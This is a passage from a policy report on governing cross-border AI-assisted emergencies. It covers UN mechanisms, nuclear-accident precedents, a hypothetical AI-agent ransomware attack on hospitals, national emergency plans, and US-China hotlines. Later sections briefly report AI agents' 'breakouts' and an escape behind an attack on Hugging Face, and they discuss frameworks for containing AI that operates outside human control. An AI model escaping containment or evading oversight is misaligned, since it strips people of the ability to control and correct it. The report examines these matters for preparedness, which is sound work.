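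Tonga gave a more encouraging example at the same meeting. When attackers hit its health system in 2025, partners sent help quickly, and Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later publicly attributed the attack together. Tonga credited relationships its officials had built before the attack. CERTs have spent decades building such relationships, and their staff can exchange technical evidence without waiting for diplomats. However, CERTs usually have no authority over servers in other countries and often have little over servers in their own.

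The forum where these states met is permanent. The General Assembly created it in resolution 80/16, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* cautions that making the forum permanent resolves less than it might appear to, because the forum inherited two decades of disagreement along with the norms and the directory.

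### What became of the UN's newer plans

An AI catastrophe could involve several of these bodies at once. In a policy brief, the United Nations once proposed an Emergency Platform for such complex global shocks. The platform would have been a set of protocols for the Secretary-General to activate when needed, not a standing organisation. Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* identified unresolved problems over who could trigger it, with what authority and with whose resources.

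Governments agreed to much less in the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* commits the organisation only to "consider approaches" to a stronger response, within existing authorities. Officials set up an internal task team, wrote a short paper mapping existing mechanisms, and planned to consult states in late 2025. IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks in 2025-2031* records that the Secretary-General also promised to finish standard operating procedures by December 2025. These procedures could help UN agencies avoid working against each other, but they would not give the UN authority over a government or a company. There is no public sign that states have approved the platform itself.

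The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. The panel assesses evidence and has no role in responding to emergencies, but it could be useful after one because governments that distrust each other might accept its explanation of what a model had been able to do.

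The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum for all 193 UN members. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The analysis found very little in the participants' statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Access to the technology was a much more common theme. Similarly, the first two areas of agreement listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* are AI's promise for development and the unequal capacity to use it.

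The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek "common understandings" on priorities before a wider review that September. States still disagree about what institutions AI governance needs. Emergency contacts could be one of the priorities, but the mandate does not require this.

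### Why a nuclear accident is simpler

International rules are much clearer for a nuclear accident. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until after Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, observes that Cold War tensions had previously blocked such agreements and credits the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with providing a place to negotiate.

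One convention requires a state to notify others at once if an accident may send significant radiation across a border. The state must tell them, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. The duty covers accidents involving private operators under the state's jurisdiction as well as government reactors. The other convention lets a state ask for help even if the accident began elsewhere. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the help within its own territory.

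Even these conventions don't put one leader in charge of the whole response. Each government leads the response in its own country, and the IAEA passes on information and arranges help. This suggests that countries can manage without a worldwide commander if they know who must inform whom, and when.

Copying the nuclear accident conventions for AI would be difficult because they place the duty to notify on the state where the accident happened. A reactor has a known location and a licensed operator, and instruments can trace its fallout. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented servers tries to hide their location, their identity and any traces of the attack. The victims will usually be the first to know, and the state where the attack originated may not learn of it until after every other state involved.

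### A hospital attack, hour by hour

Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model that a company in country A published a year earlier. The group rents servers in B, runs AI agents on them and sends the agents' traffic through hijacked computers in E, so that the attack appears to come from E. At midnight the agents start locking hospital systems in C, and an hour later they start on those in D. Assume, generously, that all five states belong to the UN and INTERPOL and have joined the cyber directory.

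For the first two hours, C and D act alone under their own emergency laws. Doctors cancel operations and turn ambulances away, while engineers disconnect networks. No worldwide treaty requires C to warn D, although European Union law would if both were members. A quick message from C's CERT to D's might save many of D's hospitals, but someone in C would have to think of sending it while handling the emergency.

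The WHO's rules offer little help at this stage, even if people are dying. An international health emergency requires a risk that disease will spread between countries, and locked computers alone do not meet that definition. The WHO could still send medical teams or supplies if C and D asked.

At about 3 a.m., investigators in C trace the traffic to E. C's diplomats can use the directory to ask E for an explanation. E does not have to reply, but it has good reason to. If C takes countermeasures now and E turns out to be innocent, those countermeasures are unlawful even if C honestly believed the evidence. E's officials examine the hijacked computers and find that someone abroad is controlling them. Now that they know this, they should copy the logs, which may be the only proof of E's innocence, and then disconnect the computers if they can.

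E's logs lead to B by 6 a.m. The police in C cannot seize a server in B, because a state may not enforce its laws on another's territory without permission. They can use INTERPOL or a cybercrime treaty's 24-hour network to ask B's police to preserve the data. Data can be preserved within hours, but formal requests to hand it over often take months. The hosting company could act sooner than any of the governments by closing the group's account for breaking its terms of service.

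C now wants the servers turned off immediately because its patients are on failing equipment. D's investigators think the servers hold the keys that would unlock the hospitals' files, and want them left running until someone has copied those keys. Neither country can overrule the other, and neither the UN nor INTERPOL can decide between them. The decision belongs to B because international law gives it the most authority over the source of the attack, though B has lost nothing and may have only one official on duty.

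If B hesitates until noon, C could break into the servers itself. That would arguably violate B's sovereignty, although C might plead necessity, a narrow legal excuse for protecting an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The plea would fail if C seriously damaged an essential interest of B, for example by disabling a clinic that used the same data centre. C could also take countermeasures against B for failing to act, but only if due diligence is a binding duty, and governments disagree about whether it is.

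By evening, experts have recognised the model as the one from A. A's government did not direct the attack and had no specific duty to prevent it. The developer cannot withdraw the model, but its engineers may know how the agents are likely to behave or how to confuse them. No treaty requires the company or A's government to share that knowledge with C and D. C and D would have to ask for it, and fear of lawsuits could delay the answer.

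On the second day, C and D take the matter to the Security Council, which could order B to disconnect the servers. B will probably have disconnected them, or the group will have moved to servers in another country, long before the diplomats agree on a text. If the group has moved, the requests to preserve data and disconnect servers have to be made again, to that country's government.

If B later identifies the group's members on its territory but refuses to arrest them, C could invoke the "unwilling or unable" argument, which only some states accept. But if the hospitals are working again and no further attack is coming, force would look more like punishment than defence, and international law does not permit armed punishment. C would be left with extradition requests, sanctions and pressure on B.

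### Treaty texts drafted in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues judge that no international institution yet looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis. They note that the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. They mainly propose drafting agreements in advance, so that governments can adopt them when a crisis makes them willing to do so.

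Chatham House sets three conditions for such texts. Governments must settle the core in advance, including the main obligations and the wording. The rest should be modular, so that negotiators can fit it to the sector and the kind of crisis. States must also be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms. The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it.

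Chernobyl may be a better precedent than Kigali. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on exchanging information about radioactive releases in 1985. Few governments paid them much attention, but after the explosion negotiators worked from them and reached agreement in only five months. This supports the claim that prepared texts speed up agreement, though it also helped that the Soviet government was embarrassed and that the countries downwind wanted much the same thing.

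Even five months is too long for a hospital that has to reopen by morning. A treaty that governments sign only after a catastrophe can improve the response to the next one, and the paper is mainly about how the world governs AI after a crisis. Governments could shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, before their parliaments ratify it, as Syria did when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. This would still take days, and someone would have to persuade the country hosting the servers to join.

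The paper also recommends "red lines", limits that would activate agreed protocols when crossed. These would work before any treaty was in force, but someone has to decide when a line has been crossed. If that depended on who attacked or whether AI was involved, governments could argue for weeks. A line based on effects would be easier to apply. For example, countries could agree to open a joint call within two hours whenever a cyberattack closed hospitals in more than one of them, without having to identify the attacker first.

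Some of the paper's other proposals need less agreement and might help sooner. The paper suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, since an organisation can adopt its own procedures without a treaty. It acknowledges that forums that work by consensus are probably too slow for an emergency, and recommends back-channels for the first hours. With a protocol, Vanuatu's few officials would at least know which of their many channels to use, although the protocol could not make B disconnect a server.

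The paper's lessons from past crises suggest that comprehensive rules are most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers equally, but the hospital attack harms only C and D. Another of its lessons is that responses to narrow technical crises are easier to coordinate, because experts can handle them without leaders having to negotiate. The attack might therefore lead to a fairly good response among specialists but no new law.

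If governments drafted only one text, a short and modest one would probably be the most useful. It could take the duty to notify from the 1986 conventions but apply it to the first state to suffer serious harm, whatever the cause. States that host servers would promise to preserve evidence and answer urgent requests within a few hours. Each victim state would keep command on its own territory, and the parties would agree beforehand on how to settle a conflict like the one between C and D. Governments have already accepted most of these ideas for nuclear reactors. The promise to answer within hours would be the hardest to obtain, because it would let foreign governments decide how quickly a country's police and courts must act.

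## National emergency plans and the part of AI companies

If each victim state keeps command on its own territory, it must still choose who exercises it. The major governments already assign someone to lead the response to a cyberattack, an epidemic or a bombing, and that person would presumably keep the lead if the attacker had used AI. Their plans mostly leave out who contacts the AI's developer, who may order a model shut down, and who weighs the benefit of a shutdown against the disruption. Often only a private company can shut the model down.

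### The United States

American plans mostly sort emergencies by the harm, not by the attacker's tools.

| Emergency | Who limits the damage | Who looks for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The owner of the network, with help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | FBI |
| Epidemic | Department of Health and Human Services, with state health departments | FBI, if someone may have caused it deliberately |
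| Bombing or shooting | State and local services, with help from FEMA | FBI |

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama signed in 2016, sets out the arrangements for cyberattacks. Besides the roles in the table, it makes the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responsible for intelligence support. In a significant incident, the agencies form a coordination group, but no member commands the others, and the hospital or company under attack keeps control of its own network.

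An epidemic is harder to manage if it may be an attack, because doctors and criminal investigators need access to the same patients and samples. The lead agency can also change during a response. The US health department led the federal response to Covid-19 until March 2020, when President Donald Trump moved the coordinating role to FEMA.

The federal aid available after an AI attack would depend partly on the kind of damage. The Stafford Act, the main US law on federal disaster aid, defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", a fire, flood or explosion. A cyberattack that causes none of these doesn't obviously qualify. The president could still declare an "emergency", which the Act defines broadly enough to include a blackout caused by AI agents, but this allows less aid.

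No published federal emergency plan seems to treat AI as a distinct cause of emergencies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents. It also proposed that the Department of Homeland Security run a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 would require both exercises on how advanced AI could cause acute national security crises and written plans for the government's response.

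Other measures from that month mostly apply before an attack. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to carry out tasks related to the secure release of frontier models. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a memorandum meant to speed up military and intelligence use of AI and protect models from foreign theft.

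California has an arrangement closer to emergency management. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services handles disasters, but it could not lead a national response.

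### What became of the "AI Force"

In September 2026 Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force". He likened it to the Space Force, a branch of the American military, and said he would also name an AI "czar" (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026). He offered few details about the force's mission, authority or place in government (Graham, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, 2026).

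On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which would coordinate federal work on AI as a task force rather than a military service. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

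The deadline for the group's report runs from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, so the report should arrive around 12 February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the group agreed at the same meeting to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

The Force may yet take on a role in emergencies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In November its members discussed national standards for such reports. They also looked for ways to let banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin,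 2026). A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire the following month, which could make those firms more cautious.

So far, though, the Force is an advisory and coordinating body. Nothing public gives it a control room or the power to instruct an agency or a company during a crisis. Clayton's office has a role in a cyber emergency, and the Justice Department has set up a separate AI task force that will serve as its main link to the Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). CISA is missing from public discussion of the Force. Experts said that without CISA, the Force could struggle when it works with the operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

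If an attack came that winter, the president could call on the Force or on the FBI, CISA and the health department. The Force is closer to him, but the agencies have the experience and the legal duties. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, want the Force to prepare for the worst cases without waiting for the argument over safety and innovation to end. They note that its recommendations will reportedly cover how Washington should respond to AI incidents. The Force could use those recommendations to specify whether it or the agencies would be in charge.

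### Whether China is the only country with a plan

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. They cite China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster, and separate guidelines that set out severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

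A general emergency plan can mention a danger without setting out how to respond to it. The guidelines are mainly technical advice for companies that provide generative AI, so they help a firm handle an incident but don't specify which ministry would lead a national response. Chinese law sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order, each with its own responsible bodies. The health authorities would probably lead the medical response to an AI-assisted epidemic, and the Cyberspace Administration of China would coordinate the response to a cyberattack. The United States divides responsibility by type of harm in much the same way.

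China seems to be ahead of the other governments considered here in naming AI in its top-level emergency plan. It doesn't appear to have published a dedicated AI crisis plan with a lead authority, so it isn't established that China is ahead in planning specifically for AI crises.

China has a clearer chain of command above its ministries. The State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge of the most serious emergencies under the leadership of the Communist Party, which can also instruct provinces and companies. Since November 2025, Chinese operators of critical networks have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other operators within four hours.

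A strong chain of command works only if its leaders hear bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the illness that became known as Covid-19. An engineer who suspects that a Chinese company's model has helped an attacker might be reluctant to speak up for fear of similar treatment. Foreign governments may also doubt China's denials of involvement because its government has so much central control.

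### Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents through its existing crisis framework. The framework assigns a leader to each listed hazard. For a cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. The National Coordination Mechanism can quickly bring together officials and infrastructure operators.

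Grundy and Sadler object that AI incidents don't match any listed hazard. A cyber incident, by definition, affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If a chatbot coaches someone through making a biological weapon, it may have worked as designed, with no breach. Officials who treated the case as a cyber incident would bring in the wrong people and follow the wrong response plan. Grundy and Sadler want AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts to know the emergency managers before an incident, and officials to have agreed by then who can authorise restricting a model.

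Their example shows both the strength and the limits of their case. Once people fell ill, Australia's health authorities would lead the medical response and the police would look for the attacker, whatever the framework said about AI. The confusion would mostly affect the earlier stage, when a company has noticed something alarming but no patient has reached a hospital, which is also when an official could do the most good.

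The United Kingdom gives each kind of emergency a lead department, such as the health department for a pandemic and the Home Office for a terrorist attack. In a cyberattack, the National Cyber Security Centre leads the technical response. Ministers coordinate the response to the most serious emergencies in a committee called COBR. A department would be leading the response to an AI-assisted attack within minutes of the first casualties, but another might take over as investigators learned what kind of attack it was.

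Britain's emergency powers also depend on an event's effects. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. Ministers would not have to prove that AI was involved, or that there had been an attack, before making emergency regulations. They could probably order a data centre in Britain, but not one abroad, to disconnect a customer if that was proportionate.

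The European Union has rules for both the model and the damage. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, sets the limits for a first report:

- two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
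- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach of the model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to people's health, property or the environment

A hospital hit by such an attack must report it sooner than the AI company. A separate law, NIS2, requires it to send an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours. The difference makes some sense, because a hospital knows at once that its computers have stopped, while a developer may take days to learn that its model was involved. But a report on the second day would come too late to help stop an attack that moves between countries within an hour.

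In June 2025, EU governments adopted a plan for responding to cyber crises. It covers incidents that exceed one member state's capacity or have a significant impact on at least two, which is close to this report's definition of a catastrophe. National technical teams exchange evidence, a network of national crisis officials called EU-CyCLONe prepares options, and governments' representatives in the Council make the political decisions. Each state still commands its own response. The plan applies whatever caused the incident, so it can be used without first showing that AI was involved. It would do little for an epidemic, which falls under separate EU health rules.

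### What companies can do that governments cannot

A government can arrest suspects, close borders and order people to stay at home, but it usually can't see what someone has asked a chatbot to do. The company that runs the model can often see the requests, look for similar ones from other accounts, and match payment details or internet addresses to work out which accounts belong together. It can close those accounts under its terms of service, without a court order. If that isn't enough, it can block a type of request for everyone or stop running the model. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures.

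These powers make a company indispensable to the response but do not equip it to lead. It cannot treat patients or search a house, and its staff may not know that their customer has just cut off a city's electricity. It also has reasons to play down its own part. American law permits communications providers to give user data to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to.

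OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company presents it alongside other controls on its own training and research. It is therefore mainly a remedy for accidents inside OpenAI, such as another escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, rather than a way to stop a criminal among millions of paying customers.

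The 35 seconds also exclude the time before the order, when someone has to notice the problem, understand it and get permission to act. Constantin writes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, and that outside researchers sometimes found them first. Late disclosure doesn't prove that a company noticed late, but the delay before an order is likely to matter far more than whether the halt takes 35 seconds or five minutes.

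Halting AI services can itself cause harm. Wilkinson and colleagues include a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers among their crisis scenarios because it could bring down systems that depend on them, including banking, healthcare and food distribution. An official who ordered every provider to stop would cause the same failure. Suspending a few accounts is much safer, if the company has found the right ones.

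These measures work poorly with an open-weight model, because its developer cannot switch it off. A website that hosts the model can delete its copy, and a cloud company can cut off an attacker who rents its computers. But if the attacker runs a copy on their own machines, the police would have to find and seize it. A plan that relies on calling the developer therefore needs a separate procedure for open-weight models.

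### How the United States made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes this and other interventions as a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

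The episode is the best evidence so far that a state can control access to a frontier model. The US government relied on its existing power over the company, without needing a new AI law or a declared emergency. The company ran the models on computers it controlled, so it could withdraw them from every customer. This sets a precedent for governments that doubt whether they could make a company act in a catastrophe.

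It is a weaker precedent for governments elsewhere. Australia could ask Anthropic to suspend a model that an attacker was using against Sydney's hospitals, and the EU could restrict the model's sale in Europe, but neither could easily stop an American company from serving customers in a third country. They would have to persuade the US government to do that. If the US government withdrew a model for its own reasons, a hospital abroad that relied on it would lose the service without any say in the decision.

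The Commerce Department also acted before a catastrophe, against a company that complied. It could not have used export controls to recall an open-weight model, and a foreign developer with no business in the United States might have ignored the order.

### Gruetzemacher's framework for the response

Even if the government and the company both want to act, they still need to know how much to switch off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a way to match the response to the danger. The framework is about AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, not misuse by criminals, but much of it could apply to AI agents that keep attacking on a criminal's behalf.

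The response has two steps. Containment stops the incident by cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to operate. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger before anyone lifts the restrictions, since the system could otherwise start again. In a criminal attack, containment would mean closing the group's accounts, and neutralisation would mean finding its backup servers, stolen passwords and, preferably, its members. The framework is about AI that has escaped human control, so it doesn't cover finding the people behind an attack.

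Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from adversaries. In an accident, the danger comes from systems that interact too fast, so an automatic circuit breaker can separate them and engineers can restart them later, as stock exchanges do after a sudden fall in prices. Because an adversary adapts, officials should escalate deliberately, authorise each harsher step at a higher level, and keep it in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

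| Severity | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no significant restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, required human checks |
| Class 1: significant restrictions | Parts of the network or particular data centres go offline | Regulators order emergency shutdowns across sectors |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Power and production stop | Several countries shut down systems together |

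The framework partly answers who should lead. In class 0, the developer can often stop the incident without outside help. Class 1 requires public authorities with power over networks and data centres. For class 2, Gruetzemacher wants authorisation from the highest political level, since shutting down infrastructure could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The framework doesn't cover detection, verification or geopolitics, so it leaves open which country's leader should decide when the data centre is in one country and the victims are in another.

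Human attackers could also exploit the safety mechanisms themselves. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, disconnecting systems if the breaker itself is compromised. That is sensible against a runaway AI, but a gang that wants a blackout could cause one by attacking the breaker. A footnote raises the more drastic possibility of protocols that would begin a class 2 shutdown by default when nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure. An attacker might then be able to start the shutdown by disabling their telephones.

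False alarms add to the risk. A national breaker that tripped wrongly on one day in a thousand would cause an unnecessary shutdown about every three years. Gruetzemacher accepts that, for this reason, circuit breakers are generally a poor fit for class 2. For catastrophes caused by non-state actors, it seems wise to limit automatic breakers to small, reversible steps, such as suspending one customer's agents for ten minutes while someone investigates.

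### A crisis role for AI security institutes

In an AI emergency, someone has to tell the president or minister what class of incident it is. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety and security institutes to have formal crisis-response mandates and matching funding, as well as advisory or monitoring roles. They also want governments to define in advance the conditions that would trigger special decision-making powers, and to make those powers democratically accountable. Companies would need working shutdown protocols and ways to distribute urgent fixes.

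AISI in Britain and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are a reasonable choice because they employ people who test frontier models and already know the developers' engineers. Unlike most health or energy ministries, they could judge in the first hours of a blackout whether AI agents seemed to have carried out the attack, which models were capable of it, and whether suspending one was likely to help.

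A formal role for an institute could mean anything from a duty to answer calls at night to the power to order a model shut down. The argument for giving it that power is speed, because AI agents might do hours of extra damage if every order had to go through ministers. But an institute has no democratic mandate to decide, for example, that a hospital should lose a service to protect a bank. Its access also depends largely on companies' cooperation, and a company may share less with a body that could shut down its product at short notice.

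Dividing the work between the institute and ministers would meet most of this objection. The institute could have a legal right to the company's logs and technical help during an emergency, and a duty to give ministers a recommendation within, say, an hour. A minister would decide and answer for the decision in parliament. The institute could take the smallest steps, such as briefly suspending suspicious accounts, on its own and explain them afterwards.

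Secrecy is harder to deal with. An institute's advice would draw on companies' trade secrets, classified intelligence and details that could help another attacker. The institute could not publish all of this during the crisis, but people who lose a service, or a foreign government that comes under suspicion, would want more than an assurance. Governments do not always volunteer information even outside emergencies. In early November 2026, the US administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Cleared members of parliament or judges could see the evidence within days, and the institute could publish most of it once engineers had fixed the weakness, but neither step would persuade a rival government in the first few hours.

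Emergency powers tend to remain in force after the emergency ends, and governments would be tempted to use a power to switch off AI services during a protest or an election. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has useful limits. Emergency regulations expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and they lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament if it does not approve them. Ministers relied on other laws even during Covid-19, so nobody knows how well these limits would work in an emergency.

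Older emergency powers may not fit an attack by a non-state actor. The US Communications Act lets the president close wire communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. If a criminal gang used AI to carry out an attack, a president who wanted that power would have a reason to call the attack a threat of war, which would suggest that a foreign state was behind it.

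## Crisis channels between the United States and China

After an AI-assisted catastrophe, the United States might want a Chinese company to close an attacker's accounts, while China might want to know that American forces were not about to retaliate. The two governments have set up three hotlines since 1998, and in September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. However, Chinese officials have often declined to answer American calls during past crises.

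### How a hotline works

During the Cold War, Soviet diplomats in Washington relied on a messenger to carry their telegrams to the Western Union office. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, uses this story to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

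The link between Washington and Moscow carried text rather than voice, which gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied. Someone on duty receives the message, translators work on it, and an official with enough authority decides on an answer. Communication can fail at any of these points even if the equipment works. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the two governments used the link dozens of times. A 1971 agreement added planned missile launches and accidents with nuclear weapons to the subjects on which each side should contact the other, so officials had less to decide during an emergency.

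A hotline lets a government make a claim but not prove it. If Washington had asked Beijing about the Chinese ship that a chatbot wrongly linked to nuclear weapons, a denial would have sounded much the same whether or not it was true. A message is more useful if it includes something the other side can check, such as the logs of a hijacked server or the genetic sequence of a virus.

### Calls that nobody answered

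The first presidential phone link between Washington and Beijing dates from 1998. The two militaries agreed on a defence line in 2008 and added video in 2015, and a cybercrime hotline followed in 2016. Freeman and McFarland, together with Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, describe what happened when American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts in six crises.

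| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | Nobody picked up, and officials talked about 24 hours later |
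| 2020 | China's military feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | Neither Milley nor the defence secretary could reach his counterpart |
| 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defence minister refused to come to the line |

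Accounts of how China responded to the 2001 collision differ. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland write that the ambassador received a late answer. Both accounts could be right if the Americans tried more than one route.

Sources also disagree about how the defence line works. Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), write that it requires 48 hours' notice. According to Fortune, one government requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, but they can talk immediately. Fortune's account fits the balloon episode better, since the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call within hours of the shootdown. Even so, a government that took the full 48 hours would reply long after AI agents had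 finished their work.

The equipment does not seem to be the problem. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. But when the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

The full record may be better than this one, because governments keep most crisis communications secret and refused calls get more news coverage than routine conversations. In each of the six crises, one government objected to something the other had done or might do. None involved an attack on either country by a criminal or terrorist group. The cybercrime hotline is the closest match to a non-state attack, but Freeman and McFarland give no example of its use.

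### Why Beijing distrusts the idea

American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device, but many Chinese officials see it as a "seatbelt for speeders". They think it encourages the United States to take risks near China's coast because it can talk its way out of trouble afterwards. Beijing would rather American ships and aircraft stayed away. It also sees crisis procedures as a distraction from what it considers the real cause of instability, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

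Chinese strategists have also written about crises as opportunities. A government can use a crisis to show resolve or gain bargaining power, and an early phone call might give that advantage away. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring the other side.

Most of these reasons would matter less if a third party caused the emergency. Neither government would be acting recklessly, and a Chinese leader wrongly suspected of an attack would have a strong motive to talk. The successful call in 2020 supports this, because China's military thought an attack might be imminent and badly wanted information that Milley had.

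The Chinese chain of command would remain an obstacle. Freeman and McFarland explain that information in the Chinese system flows mainly downwards, and that junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. Officials are reluctant to speak until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An innocent government could look guilty during that delay only because its leaders were still deciding how to respond.

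Ruhl has suggested a partial remedy, a text-only line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that server logs had arrived without committing the leadership to anything. Washington would know its evidence had been received, but it would still need a decision from someone more senior to get the servers disconnected.

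Unofficial contacts, which diplomats call Track II, can also help when official ones stall. In 2020, people outside government passed on Chinese fears, which is partly how Milley knew he needed to call. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI is a Track II contact.

### From Geneva to the September agreement

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them the previous November. In the Brookings-Tsinghua essays, Zheng attributes the lack of substantive results to different views of the threat, different policy approaches and the change of government in the United States. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), official talks on AI safety then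 stopped for about two years.

President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted talks on AI between the two governments. According to Elmgren and Koh, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that, probably within four to eight weeks, the two countries would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's commerce ministry did not announce a first dialogue until September.

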